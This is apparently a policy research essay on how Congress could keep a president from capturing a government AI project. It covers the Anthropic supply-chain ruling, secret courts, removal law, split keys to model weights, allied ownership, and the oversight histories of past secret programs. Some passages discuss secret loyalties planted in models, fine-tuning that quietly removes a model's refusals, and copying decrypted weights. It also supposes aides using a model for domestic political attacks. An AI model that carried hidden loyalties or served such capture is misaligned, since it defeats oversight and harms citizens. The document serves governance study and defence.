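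Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law covered a contractor that was honest and open about its restrictions. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view and notes that Lin's August ruling was still in effect.

Forethought wants government AI to refuse illegitimate orders as one safeguard against capture, but the majority's reading could weaken that safeguard. The Pentagon might be able to exclude a supplier that openly trained such refusals into its model, if officials considered the refused tasks authorized and necessary. Congress could prevent this by stating in a charter that a model's refusal to break the law isn't a supply chain risk.

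According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority also excused the Pentagon's procedural failures because hearing from Anthropic first wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin, by contrast, had found that Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of its technology. If judges excuse an official for skipping a hearing because he had already made up his mind, they weaken the requirement in the cases where people most need it.

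Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defense work, but other agencies can still use it.

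None of these judges decided whether the military could use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's suit was about how the government treated a supplier. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still use another company's model to do what Anthropic had refused to help with.

### If the government were the developer

Anthropic avoided most of the usual barriers to court review. Officials had named it publicly, and it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue. Section 4713 lets a company that receives an exclusion notice petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, according to Lawfare. The government filed its whole record in the California case publicly, so it never needed the state secrets privilege. The government might have had another way to block that case, because the law appears to rule out court review when the government limits disclosure of its decision,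 though Anthropic had several possible ways around that, according to Lawfare's analysis of the dispute.

A centralized project would have no independent company to bring such a suit. Its director couldn't easily take the president to court over an improper order, because judges seldom hear disputes within the executive branch. Its engineers would have weaker speech rights than Anthropic. The First Amendment doesn't protect what government employees say as part of their official duties, so an engineer dismissed for writing an internal memo about misuse would have to rely on whistleblower laws.

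Some people could still sue:

| Possible plaintiff | Injury | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Private lab that lost its chips to the project | Delayed work and lost sales | Judges defer to claims of military need |
| Engineer dismissed for refusing an order | Lost job | Officials can revoke a clearance with little review |
| Defendant prosecuted with the model's help | The prosecution itself | Proving that officials singled them out |
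| Person whose records officials searched | Lost privacy | Finding out about the search |
| House of Representatives | Withheld records or illegal spending | Unsettled law and long delays |

The private lab has the best case in this table, but it would be suing over chips and might know nothing about how officials used the finished model. Defendants are closer to the misuse, but O'Keefe notes that they rarely prove selective or vindictive prosecution. Under a 1996 Supreme Court ruling, they usually need evidence that prosecutors spared similar people before a judge will order the government to hand over its files. An AI system's logs might contain that evidence, since they could show that officials had searched for one party's donors and ignored the other's. But a defendant would usually need some evidence from elsewhere before a judge would order the government to release the logs.

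If a few private developers stayed independent, they could still be plaintiffs, but Congress would also have to find someone able to challenge in court how officials use the government's own model.

### A court that meets in secret

Congress could create a permanent court for classified AI cases, with technical advisers and with judges and staff who have security clearances. The nearest model is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress established in 1978 to decide whether the government may monitor suspected spies and terrorists. The chief justice chooses its 11 judges from the federal district courts for terms of up to seven years. They usually hear applications in secret, with only the government's lawyers present.

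An AI court like this could act before any injury occurs. Officials who wanted to connect the project's model to an American's tax records would first have to tell a judge whom they were looking for and why. This would remove the standing problem, because the government would bring the case, much as police do when they ask for a search warrant. A judge might also recognize that a search was political when the Hastings-Woodhouse board had no grounds to refuse it.

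The same court wouldn't be suited to approving training runs. The Constitution limits federal judges to deciding cases, and deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train looks more like management than approving a search warrant does. Congress would do better to give that decision to the board and let the new court rule on whether the project obeyed the board.

The main objection to such a court is that it hears mostly one side. From 1979 to 2012, the surveillance court received nearly 34,000 applications and denied 11. Its defenders reply that it makes the government improve many applications before approving them. The court's presiding judge reported that about a quarter of the applications from one three-month period in 2013 had changed substantially. That makes the court look less like a rubber stamp, but a judge can only ask the government to fix problems he knows about.

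The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them, including the omission of information that would have weakened the case against Page. No opposing lawyer had been there to look for these problems. A court reviewing an AI project would face a similar risk if officials left out the political reason for a search.

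Congress had already tried to make the court less one-sided. In 2015 it told the judges to appoint an independent expert, called an amicus curiae, in cases that raised new or significant legal questions, unless they thought it inappropriate. It also required the government to review important opinions for publication. The Page applications concerned an extremely sensitive person but raised ordinary legal questions, so this reform didn't give him an advocate. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to extend the experts' role to more sensitive cases and give them better access to evidence, but the bill never became law. In 2024 Congress allowed some of its leaders to attend the court's hearings.

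A court for an AI project could instead have a permanent lawyer to argue against the government, with a security clearance and a technical staff, who took part in every case about an American citizen. That lawyer should get the project's logs from the auditor and not only from the officials making the request. Otherwise, a judge might see an application to search 200 people's records that looked reasonable, without learning that the model had first listed 5,000 people and that someone had removed every member of the president's party. The lawyer would also need a way to appeal. Critics might argue that the lawyer had no standing because the lawyer had not been injured, but Congress could require the court itself to send disputed approvals to a higher court.

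Some reformers would also let the chief judges of the appeals courts share the choice of judges, instead of leaving it to the chief justice alone. This would make it harder for one person to shape the court and would have few drawbacks.

The court would also need to hear complaints, because a court that only ruled on the government's requests could not check officials who never asked permission. Board members, auditors and project staff could report to the court that officials had used the model without permission. Congress could give the court power to examine classified records despite the state secrets privilege, and to notify the people affected so that they could sue. Even then, the judges would have to learn of the misuse from the logs or from someone inside the project willing to tell them.

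## Whether decision authority can be divided so that a president cannot take it back

A board can bind an AI project only if the president can't replace its members at will. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give a board of experts binding authority over training and internal use. If the president could replace members who refused a training run, their refusal would only delay it. For most of the past century, Congress tried to prevent such replacements by letting presidents dismiss certain officials only for a good reason, a rule known as for-cause protection. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that this protection is unconstitutional for a typical independent agency.

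### How presidents gained the power to dismiss board members

The Constitution sets out how officials are appointed but mentions no way to remove them except impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld President Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. It reasoned that a president who has to carry out the laws must be able to dismiss the people who do it for him.

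Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court made a large exception. President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over political disagreements, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died, and his executor sued for his lost pay. The justices unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. They described the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members weren't using the president's power. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection.

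The Court later narrowed the exception. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it struck down for-cause protection for the single director of an agency. It still allowed protection for members of multimember expert agencies without substantial executive power, and for some lower officials with limited duties. A board of AI scientists might have qualified at that point.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, because her service didn't fit his administration's priorities. A lower court ordered her reinstatement. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so everyone who uses part of it must answer to him, and voters then know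 whom to blame when something goes wrong.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Roberts's argument about blame is also weaker for a secret project.

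### Whether an AI board could be an exception

The Federal Reserve kept its independence. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided five to four on the same day, the Court upheld the rule that a president can remove the Fed's governors only for cause. The president must also give a governor notice and a chance to answer the charges, and a judge can order that the governor stay in office during a lawsuit. The inspectors general whom Trump dismissed in 2025 failed to get such an order.

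The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), a legal analysis for Congress, calls this the only exception so far for high-level officials. The exception rests on the precedent of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept largely free of presidential control. Future exceptions may need similar precedents from the founding era. A board that supervises a government research program has no obvious one, so calling it a "Federal Reserve for AI" probably wouldn't protect it.

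The Court also said that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own functions, such as gathering information. Congress could therefore probably protect a board's members from removal if the board only inspected the project and reported on it. It probably could not protect the members of a board that could forbid a training run, because that board would be deciding how the executive branch runs its own program. The board's defenders could point out that it would restrain only the government, while the FTC regulates private companies. That distinction seems unlikely to persuade the current majority, because managing a federal program is ordinary executive work.

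The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse used as a model for binding decisions, has the same problem. Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, a year before the ruling.

Writing for-cause protection into the charter anyway could backfire. When the Court finds such protection invalid, it usually strikes out that provision and leaves the rest of the law in place. The board would keep its powers, and the president would control the board. Congress could add a fallback to the charter that ends the project's authority to train large models if a court strikes down the board's protection. A president would then gain much less from challenging the protection successfully.

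### Counting votes so that dismissals don't help

Voting rules may allow members to restrain the president even if he can dismiss them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. The Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind.

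Suppose the AI board has five seats, no party may hold more than three, and a training run needs four votes. If the president dismisses the two members from outside his party, the remaining three can't approve a run until the Senate confirms a fourth member. But if the charter required only four-fifths of the members then in office, those three could approve a run by themselves.

A president could get around the stricter rule by nominating a loyal independent, especially if his party controlled the Senate. Members might also vote yes to keep their jobs. The charter would have to forbid temporary appointees, or he could fill the seats without the Senate.

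The rule also has to make refusal the default, by banning large training runs that the board has not approved. The six-member Federal Election Commission needs four votes to act. Trump dismissed one of its Democrats in February 2025, and by May, after other departures, it had too few members to punish anyone, which helped the campaigns it was supposed to supervise. Without such a ban, an AI project would benefit in the same way from a board with too few members to act.

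### Several keys to the model weights

Congress could also require several officials to agree before anyone can use the model's weights. The project would encrypt the weights and divide the key among the officials. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key in 1979. Its simplest version hides the key as the point where a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph and gives each official a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and reveal the key, but one point is useless because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Using a curve instead of a line can raise the number of officials needed to three or more.

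If every keyholder has to agree, one refusal keeps the weights locked, but if any three of five can unlock them, it takes three refusals. The three-of-five rule prevents a lost key from disabling the project, but it also gives a president fewer people to persuade.

A president could dismiss a keyholder and order the replacement to cooperate. *Slaughter* left open how far Congress can protect lower officials, but Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad". According to the newspaper, she thinks the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

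A president who replaces people still risks a public backlash. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line dismissed Cox that evening. The public reaction forced Nixon to accept another prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following August. But Cox's investigation was public knowledge. If a secret project changed keyholders, outsiders might not notice unless the charter required the project to tell Congress before a new keyholder received a share.

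Giving one share to someone the president can't dismiss would be safer, such as a federal judge who treated each request like an application for a warrant. Even this would protect the weights only while they were encrypted. The project has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the computers could copy them then. Forethought therefore wants security measures that work even against the most senior people in a project. It suggests that developers could avoid making versions without safeguards, so that nobody could misuse one.

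### Several suppliers

The president can't dismiss the head of an independent company, so buying AI from several companies puts some decisions outside his chain of command. If three companies each offer a complete system, officials can get around a refusal as long as one company cooperates. But if the military requires models from all three to approve an order, any one of them can block it.

Suppose each of the three companies' models has an even chance of refusing an improper order, independently of the others. If officials could use any one of them, the order would be blocked only if all three refused, which would happen one time in eight. If all three had to approve, the order would be blocked seven times in eight. Requiring all three to approve would also block more lawful orders. If each model wrongly refused 2% of them, the three together would block nearly 6%.

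Forethought recommends a version of this for military AI, in which systems from different developers would monitor one another in high-stakes settings. It also recommends contracts that let companies veto particularly dangerous deployments, and separate companies at different stages of the supply chain. A data center's owner could then refuse to run a model even if the model's developer had given in.

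A president could undo a division of authority among companies by pressuring them all at once, since their refusals would then no longer be independent. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials can also try to exclude a company that refuses. Congress could require at least two independent suppliers for the most dangerous systems, and a president would need a new law to remove that rule.

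### A copy for Congress

Giving Congress access to the model would end the president's exclusive access but wouldn't let Congress block his use of it. Forethought proposes that the project share different abilities with different people. Those who secure critical systems would get its hacking abilities first, so that they could fix weaknesses before others exploited them. Employees and auditors would get its AI research abilities, which they would need to find hidden loyalties.

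If Congress used the model through the project's own computers, the president could cut off access or quietly provide a weaker version. Congress would be better protected if it ran its own copy, perhaps in the research office that O'Keefe proposes. *Slaughter* shouldn't let the president fire that office's staff, since they would work for Congress and wouldn't carry out the laws. Digital fingerprints could confirm that Congress had the same weights as the White House, if officials were honest about which model the White House was using. But a second copy would give foreign spies another target, probably one with weaker security than a military site.

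### Shared ownership with allies

A president can't dismiss a foreign prime minister, so authority shared with allies through joint ownership of a project would be harder to take back than authority divided among federal officials. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, draws on Intelsat, which the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications system. MacAskill proposed a similar AGI project in 2026, with the United States and eight allies as founders.

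| | Intelsat under its 1964 rules | MacAskill's AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| American share | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | 52% |
| Other founders' share | 39.9% at first | 15% in total |
| Ordinary decisions | The United States could decide alone | The United States could decide alone |
| Major decisions | American votes plus another 12.5% | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |

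Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5% of Intelsat's votes, so the United States needed some European support for major decisions. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the share of votes it needed from other members fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Europe could therefore delay those decisions but not block them indefinitely. New agreements capped the American share of votes at 40% from 1973.

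In MacAskill's plan, the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree to major decisions might matter much more than the vote count. He reserves 23% of the shares for sale in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies wouldn't get votes. Until other countries bought some of these shares, the United States would have 52 of at most 77 voting shares, just over two-thirds. It would still need five of the eight other founders to agree, so any four could block a major decision. Major decisions include the basic rules the AI follows, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights.

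Forethought's plan also has technical protections in case the United States tries to take over. The nine founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree to decrypt them. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers.

A president might withdraw from the treaty instead. President Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop him. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the Senate's approval or an act of Congress, and it could pass a similar law for an AI project. A president could also offer allies trade concessions for their votes. Allies would have strong reasons to oppose an AI system that threatened them, but might care less if the president used it against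 opponents at home. The plan would help with domestic capture only if using the system against domestic opponents counted as a major decision.

The president chose only three of the 15 directors of Comsat, the American company that managed Intelsat. Communications companies chose six and public shareholders chose the other six. An AI company with a similar board might avoid the removal rule, because the Supreme Court has treated a corporation as part of the government when the government permanently appoints most of its directors. But this would give private shareholders much of the control over AGI, and they might care more about profits than about preventing capture.

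### AI that refuses illegal orders

Congress could also require the AI itself to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. It defines agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before giving agents government power, the government should verify that they will obey the law even when someone tells them not to.

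Suppose a White House aide asks such a system to arrange a tax audit of an opposition senator. Federal law forbids the president's staff from requesting an audit of a particular person, so the system should refuse. The aide might then ask for neutral audit rules, without saying that he wants them to catch the senator's donors. The system might have no legal reason to refuse.

O'Keefe admits that law-following AI can't solve this problem alone, because using a loophole is "legal by definition". Partly for this reason, he wants Congress to approve each high-risk deployment. Forethought warns that even planting a secret loyalty may not be illegal. If it isn't, an AI doing engineering work could follow every lawful instruction and still help build systems with secret loyalties, unless Congress specifically banned them.

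The system would also need a rule for whose interpretation of the law to follow. In February 2025 Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's legal opinions as controlling. A system trained on the same rule could accept an illegal order because the president's lawyers had approved it. Congress could require the system to follow court rulings instead, and to alert someone outside the executive branch before taking an irreversible action that no court had considered. A president might object that this gave software a veto over his orders. That objection would be stronger when the law was unclear than when the order was plainly illegal.

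### Who controls the training

People who train a system to refuse illegal orders can also train it to stop refusing. Suppose Congress approved a system after tests in January, and engineers fine-tuned it in March by training it further on a small set of new examples. If those examples rewarded obedience to the White House, the system could lose some of its refusals while looking the same to its users. Forethought notes that technical staff often fine-tune models for research, which could create a version that breaks the original rules. It says nobody yet has a robust defense against this.

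Auditors could compare the fingerprint of the running model with that of the tested version. But any update to the weights changes the fingerprint, so someone would have to decide which updates were harmless. If the president's appointees decided, they could approve an update that removed the model's refusals. A board could decide instead, but it would be only as independent as its members. In the allied project, the founders would vote on the AI's basic rules, which are supposed to keep it from being loyal to any one country or person. They would still need their own engineers to check that the training followed those rules.

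For an American project, Congress could specify in law a few things the AI must refuse to do, and require outside engineers to test every update before officials used it. The engineers would be harder for the president to replace if they worked for an independent company or for Congress. Congress's employees couldn't legally block an update, but they could report a failed test, and the law would then forbid officials to use the system.

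### The nuclear comparison

Control of American nuclear weapons is divided at almost every level except the top. At least two authorized people must be present when anyone has access to a weapon. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers in a control center must turn their keys together, and a crew in another center normally has to do the same. But only the president can order a launch, and no one, including the defense secretary, can veto the order.

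These rules stop a rogue officer from starting a war, but the only protection against a reckless president is that officers might refuse an illegal order. In 2017 General John Hyten, who then commanded the nuclear forces, said he would tell the president if an order was illegal. An officer might find it hard to judge whether an order is legal in a few minutes, and the military hasn't always welcomed questions. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

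Requiring two engineers to unlock an AI model would work like the missile crew's two keys. It could stop one engineer from stealing the weights, but it wouldn't stop a president whose order both engineers obeyed. To prevent capture, unlocking the model would have to require the consent of at least one person the president doesn't control.

Presidents have sole authority over nuclear weapons largely because a missile from Russia could arrive in about half an hour. Most decisions about an AI project allow much more time. A large training run takes months to prepare, so waiting a week for another signature would rarely be dangerous. But a president might have only minutes to respond to an AI-driven cyberattack, and the case for letting him act alone would then be much stronger.

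### Delay and deadlock

After independence, most state governors could act only with the consent of a council, and many people thought this made them too weak. Partly for this reason, the drafters of the Constitution gave executive power to one person. Alexander Hamilton argued that a single executive could act with "activity, secrecy, and dispatch", and that sharing power made it harder to know whom to blame. If two agencies, three companies and nine governments approved a disastrous deployment, each could blame the others.

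Forethought acknowledges that an international project might be more bureaucratic than an American one. It could fall behind its competitors, or make mistakes that let AI escape human control. An American project could have the same problem if, for example, its keyholders couldn't agree whether to use the model to defend the power grid during an attack.

Supporters of divided control reply that only a few decisions need many people's consent. Forethought would give allies real influence over a relatively small number of decisions and let the United States run the project day to day. Intelsat worked this way and achieved global satellite coverage in 1969, five years after its founding. Its members made most decisions unanimously, and the 60-day rule limited how long some disagreements could last. But the Soviet Union didn't launch its rival system until 1971, so Intelsat never had to make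 decisions during a close race.

Congress could also let the president act alone in an emergency, within limits. For example, he could use an approved model for an approved defensive purpose for 72 hours, while the project automatically sent its logs to an outside auditor. After that, he would need the other officials' consent to continue. The exception shouldn't let anyone retrain the model or search Americans' records, since these would be the most useful powers for a president who had invented the emergency. He might also declare a new emergency every three days, so the charter should limit how often he could use the exception.

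## How quickly these checks worked in earlier secret programs

An emergency power that lasts 72 hours is safe only if someone outside the project knows when it expires. In earlier secret programs, outsiders often took years to learn what the government was doing, and those who learned early could usually do little about it. Three American programs left enough official records to measure the delays: the wartime Manhattan Project, the warrantless surveillance program that President George W. Bush began in October 2001, and the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects.

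### How the Manhattan Project got its money

President Roosevelt approved a full-scale effort to build the bomb on 28 December 1942. The plan he was given itemized about $500 million, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. By the end of the war the Army had spent about $2.2 billion, and very few members of Congress had known what the money was for. It came from the budget of the Army's engineers and from a fund called "Expediting Production", which Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson supervised. Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) called it a constant problem to get the money from Congress and still protect the secret. When he needed more money, officials told a House subcommittee in closed session that these budgets were so large because of a secret project, which they described only in general terms.

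This became harder once project leaders expected to need at least $600 million for a single year. On 18 February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues told Speaker Sam Rayburn and two other House leaders about the bomb. Four senators were told in June, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history. That made seven of the 531 members of Congress. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* puts the number told at eight and the amount Congress authorized in 1944 at $800 million. The House leaders offered to handle the money in committee so that nobody could tell what it was for. They treated the briefing as a request for help, and there is no sign that they saw it as a chance to supervise the project.

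A year earlier, Senator Harry Truman's committee investigating waste in defense work had come close to discovering the project. In June 1943 it began asking about land near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building its plutonium plant. The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* describes how General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. At one point the committee decided to visit Pasco, but the War Department refused. Truman didn't know the project existed until he became president in April 1945.

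Newspapers couldn't provide the missing oversight. In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist wrote that Truman's committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington State. The Office of Censorship, which ran a voluntary censorship system for the wartime press, had the item withdrawn before it spread widely.

Representative Albert Engel of Michigan got further than Truman because he could vote on the project's funding. In February 1945 he told Patterson that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. The House was about to debate a spending bill, so Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of what the project had spent on land, roads and housing. Stimson and another congressman persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor and promised him a visit. In May, Groves showed Engel and four colleagues around the Tennessee site for two days,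 and they left satisfied that the Army had spent the money well.

But Engel's questions were about waste, and his visit came only two months before the first bomb test. The visit gave Congress no say in whether or how to use the weapon. Secrecy also kept the project from Congress more effectively than from the Soviet Union. American counterintelligence agents knew by February 1943 that Soviet agents were getting information from the project's Berkeley laboratory, a year before Stimson told Rayburn anything.

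The government announced the Manhattan Project on 6 August 1945, after bombing Hiroshima. That November, its director, General Leslie Groves, testified before the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945). A law of August 1946 put atomic energy under a civilian commission. Nobody is known to have used the wartime project for personal power, so the case is evidence of how long a president can hide an enterprise with about 120,000 workers, but not of how quickly Congress would stop an abuse.

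### The surveillance program and the refusal of March 2004

President Bush signed the first surveillance order on 4 October 2001. It let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect some international calls and emails without a warrant, along with records of huge numbers of other calls and messages. Three weeks later, the White House told four members of Congress, the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The White House told the NSA's inspector general in August 2002, ten months after the program began.

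Learning of the program early didn't help the legislators much. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand because he couldn't show the letter to a typist. He explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't judge the program without consulting people who were. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope, and the program continued.

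The first effective objection came from the Justice Department. Until May 2003, only one lawyer in its Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, knew about the program, and he wrote the opinions that justified it. After he left, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith reviewed his work and found serious mistakes. They could act because the program expired about every 45 days and the attorney general signed each renewal.

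In March 2004, while Attorney General John Ashcroft was in the hospital, his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign the renewal of the surveillance program. On 10 March two White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask him to sign, and he also refused. President Bush renewed the program the next day without their approval. Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller on 12 March, and a week later he stopped the bulk collection of internet records, which Justice Department lawyers considered the hardest part of the program to defend.

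This was a real but narrow constraint. The bulk collection resumed in July after a Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court judge approved it, and the rest of the program continued in secret. The New York Times revealed part of it on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for more than a year at the administration's request. One of the paper's sources was Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer.

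Plaintiffs could then go to court, and in August 2006 a federal judge in Detroit ruled that the program was illegal. An appeals court threw the case out the following July because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the NSA had monitored them. By then the administration had put the remaining surveillance under orders from the surveillance court. In July 2008, nearly seven years after the program began, Congress passed a law that allowed much of it but required a judge to approve the general procedures. The law also gave telephone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits.

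The same law gave inspectors general one year to write a public report, and five of them published it on 10 July 2009. Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009) says the inspectors general interviewed more than 200 people, but Ashcroft, Yoo, former CIA director George Tenet and Cheney's aide David Addington refused to talk. The report found that the program had received too little legal review at the start and that its usefulness was unclear, according to a New York Times summary in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), from Speaker Pelosi's office.

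Even then, the public couldn't read the legal opinions that the inspectors general had criticized. National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009) cited the criticism to support the Archive's lawsuit for those opinions. The longer, classified version of the inspectors general's report stayed secret until 2015, when the New York Times won the release of a partly declassified version through a lawsuit, according to DOJ OIG, the Justice Department's inspector general's office.

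### The CIA's prisons

The CIA took custody of its first important prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, in March 2002 and began harsh interrogations that August. It briefed leaders of the intelligence committees in September. In November, a prisoner died of cold at a CIA site, and the agency's head of operations told the inspector general, John Helgerson, about the program. Some employees also told Helgerson's office that they feared the agency was violating human rights. Helgerson opened a review in January 2003.

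CIA Inspector General Helgerson finished his review, *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004), on 7 May 2004. According to the summary in The Torture Database's *Special Review*, he reported that interrogators had staged mock executions and threatened prisoners with a handgun and a power drill, apparently without permission, and had used waterboarding excessively. He also doubted that anyone could easily measure whether particular techniques produced information. His office sent the review to the Intelligence Oversight Board, a small White House panel, on 17 May, according to the CIA Inspector General's *Letter re Final Report of Special Review* (2004).

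On 4 June 2004 Tenet suspended the harsh techniques. The review was probably only part of the reason, because photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had appeared in late April, and Goldsmith was withdrawing another of the legal opinions from Yoo's time. In July the CIA got permission to use some of the techniques again. An inspector general with full access to the agency's records had worked for 16 months and helped interrupt the program for a matter of weeks.

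The Washington Post described harsh CIA interrogations in December 2002 and the agency's secret prisons in November 2005. Most members of the congressional intelligence committees knew little about the program until 6 September 2006, when the CIA briefed them hours before President Bush acknowledged the prisons in a speech. Congress passed a ban on the interrogation techniques in 2008, but Bush vetoed it. President Obama ended the program by executive order on his third day in office.

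The review became public slowly. ACLU's *CIA Office of Inspector General's May 2004 Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2009) collects the documents that the government released in August 2009 in response to a 2004 request. The Senate Intelligence Committee began its own study in 2009, and its staff went through more than six million pages of CIA records. The committee approved the study in December 2012 and published a summary on 9 December 2014, after a long argument with the CIA about what to black out. The committee's majority concluded that the CIA had given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and its own inspector general. The CIA and the committee's Republicans disputed much of this.

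### How long each step took

In the table below, "outside knowledge" means someone outside the executive branch learned the program's real purpose. A "constraint" means officials had to stop or change part of the program because of someone else's objection or a new law.

| Program | Start | First outside knowledge | First constraint | Official public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | December 1942 | February 1944, House leaders (14 months) | August 1946, civilian control law (3 years 7 months) | August 1945, government announcement (2 years 7 months) |
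| Warrantless surveillance | October 2001 | October 2001, four committee leaders (3 weeks) | March 2004, Justice Department refusal (2 years 5 months) | July 2009, inspectors general (7 years 9 months) |
| CIA detention | March 2002 | September 2002, committee leaders (5 months) | June 2004, suspension after the inspector general's review (2 years 2 months) | December 2014, Senate summary (12 years 8 months) |

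Telling a few legislators about the surveillance program early made little difference. Four of them knew about it within three weeks, but nobody constrained it until more than two years later.

A different check acted first in each program. In the Manhattan Project, it was Congress's control of funding, which got Engel a tour. Justice Department lawyers were first in the surveillance program, and the inspector general was first at the CIA. Courts acted late in both of these programs, although the Supreme Court's 2006 ruling that the Geneva Conventions protected prisoners like the CIA's was one reason Bush emptied the agency's prisons that September.

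In the surveillance program, refusal by staff mattered more than formal oversight and worked much faster. Bush changed course nine days after Comey's refusal became a crisis. Staff objections in the other programs were less successful. CIA officers at the site where Abu Zubaydah was held questioned his treatment in August 2002, and headquarters told them to continue. In July 1945, about 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it didn't reach Truman before Hiroshima. Most Manhattan Project workers couldn't have objected because they didn't know what they were making.

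Comey had advantages that these people lacked. He knew what the program did, the White House wanted his signature, and mass resignations would have been very damaging eight months before an election. Chance also played a part, since Yoo's colleagues might never have reread his opinions if he had stayed at the Justice Department. Critics who value human staff as a restraint on leaders could also cite staff turnover, because an AI system that approved a program in its first month would probably still approve it in its twentieth.

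Staff and formal oversight also depended on each other. Helgerson's review began with information from agency employees, who needed an inspector general they could tell. Brave employees and legal checks therefore don't seem to be substitutes for each other.

### A classified order, followed through each check

Suppose that in early 2027 the Pentagon has its own copy of the newest frontier model in an existing special access program. On 2 March the president signs a classified order that gives six White House aides sole use of the model and its successors. Congress has passed no charter. The aides say they need the model for strategic planning, but some use it to plan how to weaken the opposition party.

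The engineers who close everyone else's accounts would learn of the order the same day. They could refuse, but their managers could find someone else to do it, since closing an account takes minutes and needs no rare skill. The engineers also might not see anything wrong, because they would know that access had narrowed but not what the aides were asking.

Congress might hear nothing for a year. The Pentagon's annual report on special access programs is due by 1 March, so the next one would be due 365 days after the order, and the Pentagon wouldn't have to disclose in it who used the model. The requirement to give Congress 30 days' notice would apply only if the department treated the order as a new program and the defense secretary didn't waive the waiting period. The notice rules for covert action wouldn't cover the aides' domestic political work.

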